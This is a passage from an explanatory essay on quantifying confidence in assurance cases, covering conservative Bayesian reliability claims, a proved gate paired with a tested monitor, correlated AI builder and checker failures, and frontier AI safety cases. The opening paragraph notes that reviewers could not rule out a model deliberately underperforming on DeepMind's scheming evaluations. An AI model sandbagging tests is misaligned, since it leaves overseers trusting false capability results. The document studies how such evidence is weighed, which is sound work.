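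The reviewers judged that the test results moderately supported the claim that the model performed poorly on the tasks DeepMind had designed. The results only weakly supported the claim that it would lack the same abilities in real use, partly because DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming. The reviewers concluded that tests of a model's behavior cannot by themselves justify a decision with such high stakes. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or meant it as research.

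Feakins and colleagues find the same dependence on tests across the field. In one published template, the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks" rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is enough. They compare this with aviation, where engineering decisions throughout development make an aircraft safe to fly and test flights only confirm those decisions. The comparison is fair for the shop's gate, because its developers can choose a design that is easy to prove correct. Developers cannot currently assure the model itself in this way, and Feakins and colleagues themselves expect formal methods to struggle with large neural networks.

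They would fill the gap with a record of the decisions made during training, release and monitoring. Reusable templates, such as those in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), could make this easier for developers who have never written a case. But developers could also fill in a template without looking properly for hazards, and so repeat the failure of the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft, which became a paperwork exercise and missed serious dangers.

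Sometimes the evidence is weaker than a test. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. The model had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the survey asked how likely the model was to soon be able to replace an entry-level researcher, and the lowest answer it offered was "<50%". Anthropic followed up with the five people who first chose a higher answer, but one of them never directly answered the question.

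In the terms of Assurance 2.0, the measured claim was that 15 of 16 employees, some after a follow-up conversation, put the probability below one half. The useful claim was that the risk was very low. A probability of 40% would be consistent with the measured claim but not the useful one. METR, an independent evaluator, still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of its own tests and several months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

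Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review but did not use it, and METR wants future agreements of this kind to allow only redactions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review for the company's next report, in August 2026, but had not done so, according to thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

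## How much confidence the evidence supports

In the shop's assurance case, the Lean proof covers every request but doesn't give a failure rate. A clean test run lets an assessor put an upper limit on the failure rate, though it can't rule failures out. Researchers at City University in London have worked out how to express both as probabilities, so an assessor can ask, for example, how much a proof adds to a million clean trials.

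### Probability of perfection

The *probability of perfection* is how strongly an assessor believes that a component has no fault that could ever make it fail in a particular way. For the shop, that failure might be allowing a request that a forbid rule matches. The gate either has such a fault or it doesn't, so the probability describes the evidence. An assessor who puts it at 90% expects about nine in ten gates with similar evidence to be free of such faults. A proof can raise this figure, while tests put a likely upper limit on how often the gate fails if it does have a fault.

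Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out two advantages of reasoning this way. First, a perfect gate never fails, so the chance of no failures over any period is at least the probability of perfection. To be 90% sure of handling 10,000 requests without a failure, the shop could show either that the failure rate is at most about 1 in 100,000 or that the gate has a 90% chance of being perfect. Second, the probability of perfection stays the same when the mix of requests changes. Unlike the 3/n bound, it applies to attackers too, because a perfect gate has no bad input for them to find.

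### The worst case after a clean run

Let θ be the belief in perfection before testing, and suppose that a faulty gate would fail on a fraction p of requests. The gate then passes n independent trials that resemble real use. Either it is perfect, or it is faulty and was lucky. The two cases have these weights:

perfect: θ

faulty but lucky: (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ

By Bayes' rule, the chance that the gate is faulty is the second weight divided by the sum of both. Multiplying by p gives the chance that the next request fails:

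(1 − θ) p (1 − p)ⁿ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ)

Nobody knows p, and an assessor might think many values possible. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that the most pessimistic way to spread the belief in a faulty gate is to put all of it on a single value of p. The assessor can therefore try every p and keep the worst answer. With θ = 0.9 and n = 1,000, three values show the pattern:

| A faulty gate would fail on | Chance that the gate is faulty | Chance that the next request fails |
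|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 requests | 0.0005% | 5 in 100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.9% | 3.9 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.1% | 0.9 in 100,000 |

A frequent fault would almost certainly have shown up in 1,000 trials, and a very rare one is unlikely to affect the next request. The worst p is in between, close to 1/n, and gives about 4 in 100,000. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, list the same figure. There is also a quick approximation. The denominator is at least θ, and p(1 − p)ⁿ is never more than about 0.37/n, so the answer is at most about

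0.37 × (1 − θ) / (θn)

The next table gives the exact worst case for several starting beliefs.

| Belief in perfection before testing | After 1,000 clean trials | After 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 in 1,000 | 1.1 in a million |
| 50% | 2.8 in 10,000 | 2.8 in 10 million |
| 90% | 3.9 in 100,000 | 3.9 in 100 million |
| 99% | 3.7 in a million | 3.7 in a billion |

With θ = 0, the formula reduces to p, which could be almost 1, so tests add nothing under this method unless the assessor starts with some belief about the gate. That belief can be about a low failure rate rather than perfection. Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who is 99% sure that the failure rate is below 5 in 10,000. Before any testing, the expert can safely claim only a failure rate of about 1 in 100, because there is a 1% chance that the expert is wrong, and in that case the system might always fail. After 50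 trials without a failure, the claim improves to 5.7 in 10,000. But no number of trials can bring it below 5 in 10,000 unless the expert also allows some chance of perfection.

The figure for the next request is an average over two situations. Suppose the gate handles ten million requests a day, and θ is 0.9 before a million clean trials. The worst case is 0.39 wrong answers a day on average, which combines a 96% chance that the gate never fails with a 4% chance that it fails about ten times a day.

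Predictions over longer periods need a separate worst-case calculation. For an assessor with no idea of the failure rate, the chance that a clean run will be followed by another of equal length is only about 50%. That chance is at least 83% if θ is 0.5, and at least 97% if θ is 0.9. The lower bound falls towards θ as the predicted period gets longer. It is also θ against an attacker who can find any fault, because the worst case is then a fault so rare that random tests had almost no chance of revealing it.

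A single failure reduces the probability of perfection to zero, and the worst-case p then rises to almost 1. Strigini and Povyakalo think this is right because people normally withdraw a supposedly faultless product when it fails, and fixing it creates a new product that needs a new assessment. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows that an assessor can continue after a failure by stating further beliefs, such as how likely a faulty program is to have a low failure rate. To be 99% sure of 46 more successes, an assessor who initially considers every failure rate equally likely needs 4,602 trials without a failure. A more cautious assessor, who commits to only part of that belief and assumes the worst about the rest, needs about 47,000.

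All these results assume that the oracle is perfect and that the trials are independent and resemble real use. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) notes that a clean run may instead mean that the inputs were all easy, or that a mistake in the generator kept it from producing inputs that cause failures. An assessor needs separate evidence to rule these out. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that even small departures from independence can change the conclusions significantly.

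### Where a belief in perfection could come from

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest estimating θ either from the record of similar products made by the same developers with the same process, or from estimates of how many faults such a product has before verification and what share of them verification catches. Suppose components like the gate have two faults on average, and a proof with its accompanying checks removes 95% of them. That leaves 0.1 faults on average, and if faults occur independently, the chance of having none is e^(−0.1), or about 90%.

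Both sources depend on knowing that earlier products were free of faults, which nobody can know for certain. Strigini and Povyakalo instead assume that a product with a long, clean record has a failure rate close to zero, and then apply the same worst-case reasoning. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* develops the idea of using similar systems' operating records.

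The public record is good for proved code but much worse for whole products. Researchers found no errors in CompCert's verified optimiser or in the proved protocols of three distributed systems, but all four, along with lean-zip and libcrux, had faults outside the proved code. The probability of perfection has to cover everything that could make the gate fail, including its parser and wrapper. The public record may overstate the risk for a small gate, because people are more likely to write about verified software after finding a fault in it, and a small gate has less unproved code than a compiler. Even so, 90% looks optimistic for a gate whose vendor offers a proof of the decision function and little evidence about the rest.

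A mistake in θ is less serious for ordinary requests because more trials can make up for it. Lowering θ from 90% to 50% makes the worst case about seven times as bad, which running seven times as many trials offsets. A gate that decides in microseconds can run those trials in seconds. More trials don't help in the same way against attackers, so evidence about the parser and wrapper is more valuable in that case.

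Standards offer little help in choosing θ. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development metrics because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, 2014) proposed testing by experiment whether confidence in fault-freeness based on following a standard leads to sound predictions of failure-free operation.

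### A tested monitor behind a proved gate

The Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain has two systems that can shut down its reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim it was perfect. The other is hard-wired and much simpler. During licensing in the early 1990s, experts could not agree that the main system would fail at most once in 10,000 demands. According to Bishop and colleagues, a review found that a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 demands would be enough, partly because the simpler system could support a stronger reliability claim.

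Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, worked out how to combine a claim of reliability for one system with a claim of possible perfection for the other. Suppose the shop puts a monitor behind its proved gate. The monitor checks each approved refund and blocks any that it recognises as forbidden, so a forbidden refund goes out only if both programs miss it. The probability of this is limited by

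P(both miss) ≤ P(monitor misses) × P(gate is imperfect)

A perfect gate would have blocked the refund. If the gate is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that it misses every request the monitor misses. Under that assumption, both fail exactly when the monitor misses the request and the gate is imperfect. Whether the gate is imperfect is a fixed fact about the gate and doesn't depend on the request, so the two probabilities can be multiplied. If tests show that the monitor misses 1 forbidden request in 1,000, and the gate has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the limit is

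10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵

or 1 in 100,000. If the monitor were a classifier that missed 11% of forbidden requests, the limit would be about 1 in 900.

Multiplying two programs' failure rates usually underestimates the chance that both fail, because some requests are difficult for any program. If each program misses 1 forbidden request in 1,000, the chance that both miss the same one is usually more than 1 in a million.

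The result depends on several conditions, the first of which is that each program must be able to block a refund on its own. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 lost power in two engines because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate unit monitored fuel levels, but the warning computer was designed to ignore that unit's alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. One of them was still rated healthy, although it could not send commands to the pumps.

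The two programs must also share as little as possible, because both would fail if they relied on the same wrong order date or the same misunderstanding of the shop's rules. Littlewood and Rushby add a term for such common causes and suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value, which doubles the total in the example to about 2 in 100,000. If the monitor missed only 1 request in 10,000 and the gate had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being imperfect, the two probabilities would multiply to 1 in 100 million, but the added term would keep the total at about 1 in 100,000.

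Finally, the assessor's beliefs about the two programs must be independent. Suppose the same team wrote both, and the assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the team is careless. A careless team's monitor would miss 1% of forbidden requests, and its gate would have a 10% chance of being imperfect. For a careful team, both figures are practically zero. The averages are the same as before, 1 in 1,000 and 1%, but the chance that both programs fail is now 10% × 1% × 10%, or 1 in 10,000, ten times as high. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel and also treats such beliefs as dependent.

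Littlewood and Rushby describe a method, developed by Littlewood and Povyakalo, that avoids this assumption: "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% sure that the monitor misses fewer than 1 request in 1,000, and 90% sure that the gate's chance of being imperfect is below 1%, can be at least 85% sure that the product of the two probabilities is below 1 in 100,000.

A second program also adds false alarms, because either program can refuse a legitimate refund. The shop would have to weigh those refusals against the forbidden refunds the monitor stops.

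### Evidence that fails together

The same problem arises when several pieces of evidence support one component. The shop's property-based tests check the gate against requirement 2, which is also the theorem in the Lean proof. If the definition of "matches" is wrong, both the tests and the proof can succeed even if the gate is faulty. The tests would be more useful if someone who had not seen the theorem wrote the expected answers from the shop's refund policy.

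AI models that build and check software may share blind spots too. Ghanem treats independence as something to measure for each pair of builder and checker. A flaw escapes if the builder introduces it and the checker misses it, and the chance of this is

(builder's flaw rate × checker's miss rate) + covariance

The covariance is positive if the checker tends to miss flaws in the same situations where the builder tends to introduce them. Ghanem's test divides the checker's miss rate on the builder's flaws by its miss rate on flaws planted by someone else. Independent failures would give a ratio of 1. If the checker misses 40% of the builder's flaws but only 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 4, and multiplying the builder's flaw rate by the checker's miss rate on planted flaws would understate the risk by a factor of four.

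Ghanem reports two 2026 experiments on programs written by AI models. In the first, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had five coding agents, running 23 models in total, write 48 versions of a program from a classic 1980s experiment. The versions often failed together, especially where the specification was difficult or ambiguous. Majority voting among three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In the second, which used 224 problems and twelve models, voting among five versions gave less than half the improvement it would have given if the versions had failed independently. Using different models therefore helps, but much less than you would expect from multiplying their failure rates.

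Both experiments compared builders only with other builders. Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has yet directly measured whether models that build, defend and test software all fail together. A proof assistant's kernel avoids these shared failures, except when the mistake is in the specification.

### When a second argument lowers confidence

A British defence standard once suggested supporting a safety claim with two arguments, one from proof and one from statistical testing. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood examined how such diversity might help. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) then built a probability model of this pair. The model includes doubts about the specification and the test oracle, and allows these doubts to be linked. In one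 plausible example, adding the proof cut the doubt about the claim to a third of its level with tests alone.

They also found that a successful proof can lower confidence. In a simplified case, an assessor is 90% sure after clean tests that the gate's specification is right. If it is right, the assessor has no doubt that the failure rate is acceptable. If it is wrong, there is a 30% chance that the failure rate is too high, so the total doubt is 10% × 30%, or 3%.

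The assessor also expects that, even with a right specification, four gates in five have some tiny fault, too rare to matter but enough to make a proof fail. Then the proof succeeds. Littlewood and Wright cautiously assume that any program passes verification against a wrong specification. The proof therefore had a 20% chance of succeeding if the specification was right and a 100% chance if it was wrong. The chance that the specification is wrong rises to

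0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 36%

and the doubt rises to 36% × 30%, or about 11%. The assessor had thought a real proof unlikely, so its success is mainly a reason to suspect the specification.

Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether this effect occurs when real experts judge real systems. The effect rests on the assumption that a wrong specification lets everything through. The vendor can make the effect less likely by planting faults in the gate and showing that the proof then fails, which is evidence against that assumption.

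### The dispute over numerical confidence

Other researchers have tried to calculate confidence for a whole assurance case by scoring each piece of evidence and combining the scores. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) reviewed twelve such techniques for NASA and found that nine of them gave implausible answers in some examples. For two of the other three, the original papers had no worked example that Graydon and Holloway could reproduce and vary.

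A common fault was that strong evidence in one place could hide missing evidence in another. One technique calculates confidence in a computation as a weighted average of confidence in its specification and in its proof. With equal weights, a perfect proof of a worthless specification would get a middling score. Some results also depended on how people divided up the hazards. If a case covers two hazards, one with full evidence and one with none, the simple average of confidence is 50%. Splitting the first hazard into ten raises the average to 91% without any new evidence.

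Graydon and Holloway also found little evidence that the scores were accurate. One team compared its formula with the judgments of 31 master's students, which differed from the formula's results by about one step on a five-point scale. Another asked 21 safety experts whether its technique would make assessments more accurate, and 13 said it would. Neither result shows that systems with high scores tend to be safe. Graydon and Holloway want controlled experiments or historical studies before anyone relies on such scores to approve a critical system.

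Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, defend a simpler method, which they say avoids these counterexamples. It uses elementary rules of probability and accounts for how much the subclaims depend on one another. One such rule, a *Fréchet bound*, needs no assumption about dependence. If a claim requires several subclaims to be true, the doubt about the claim is at most the sum of the doubts about the subclaims. In the gate's assurance case, 95% confidence in each of the four subclaims gives at least 80% confidence in the top claim. If one subclaim has no evidence, so that the doubt about it is 100%, the guaranteed confidence in the top claim is zero, whatever the confidence in the other three.

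This addresses the problem of hidden gaps well, but it doesn't meet the demand for validation, because someone still has to judge whether confidence in a subclaim is 95% or 80%. Similarly, the mathematics of the conservative Bayesian results is proved, and taking the worst p removes one large source of guesswork, but θ is still a matter of judgment.

Judging the inputs is even harder for frontier AI. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines part of a case about misuse of AI for cyberattacks. It concludes that high confidence would be very hard to reach even for the lowest-level claims, especially those about future events, and harder still for a whole case. If a case needs ten independent claims to be true and each has 95% confidence, confidence in the whole case is about 60%. To reach 95% overall, each claim would need about 99.5%.

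Some assessors therefore put less weight on a single number. The external reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming inability case, for example, graded the evidence in words and listed the remaining doubts, which gives a developer specific problems to address, such as a missing test to run.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* also suggests that different arguments for the same claim might raise confidence in it. A developer could argue both that a model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack and that its safeguards would block the attempt. Both arguments would still fail if they relied on the same set of test attacks and that set left out the method a real attacker used.
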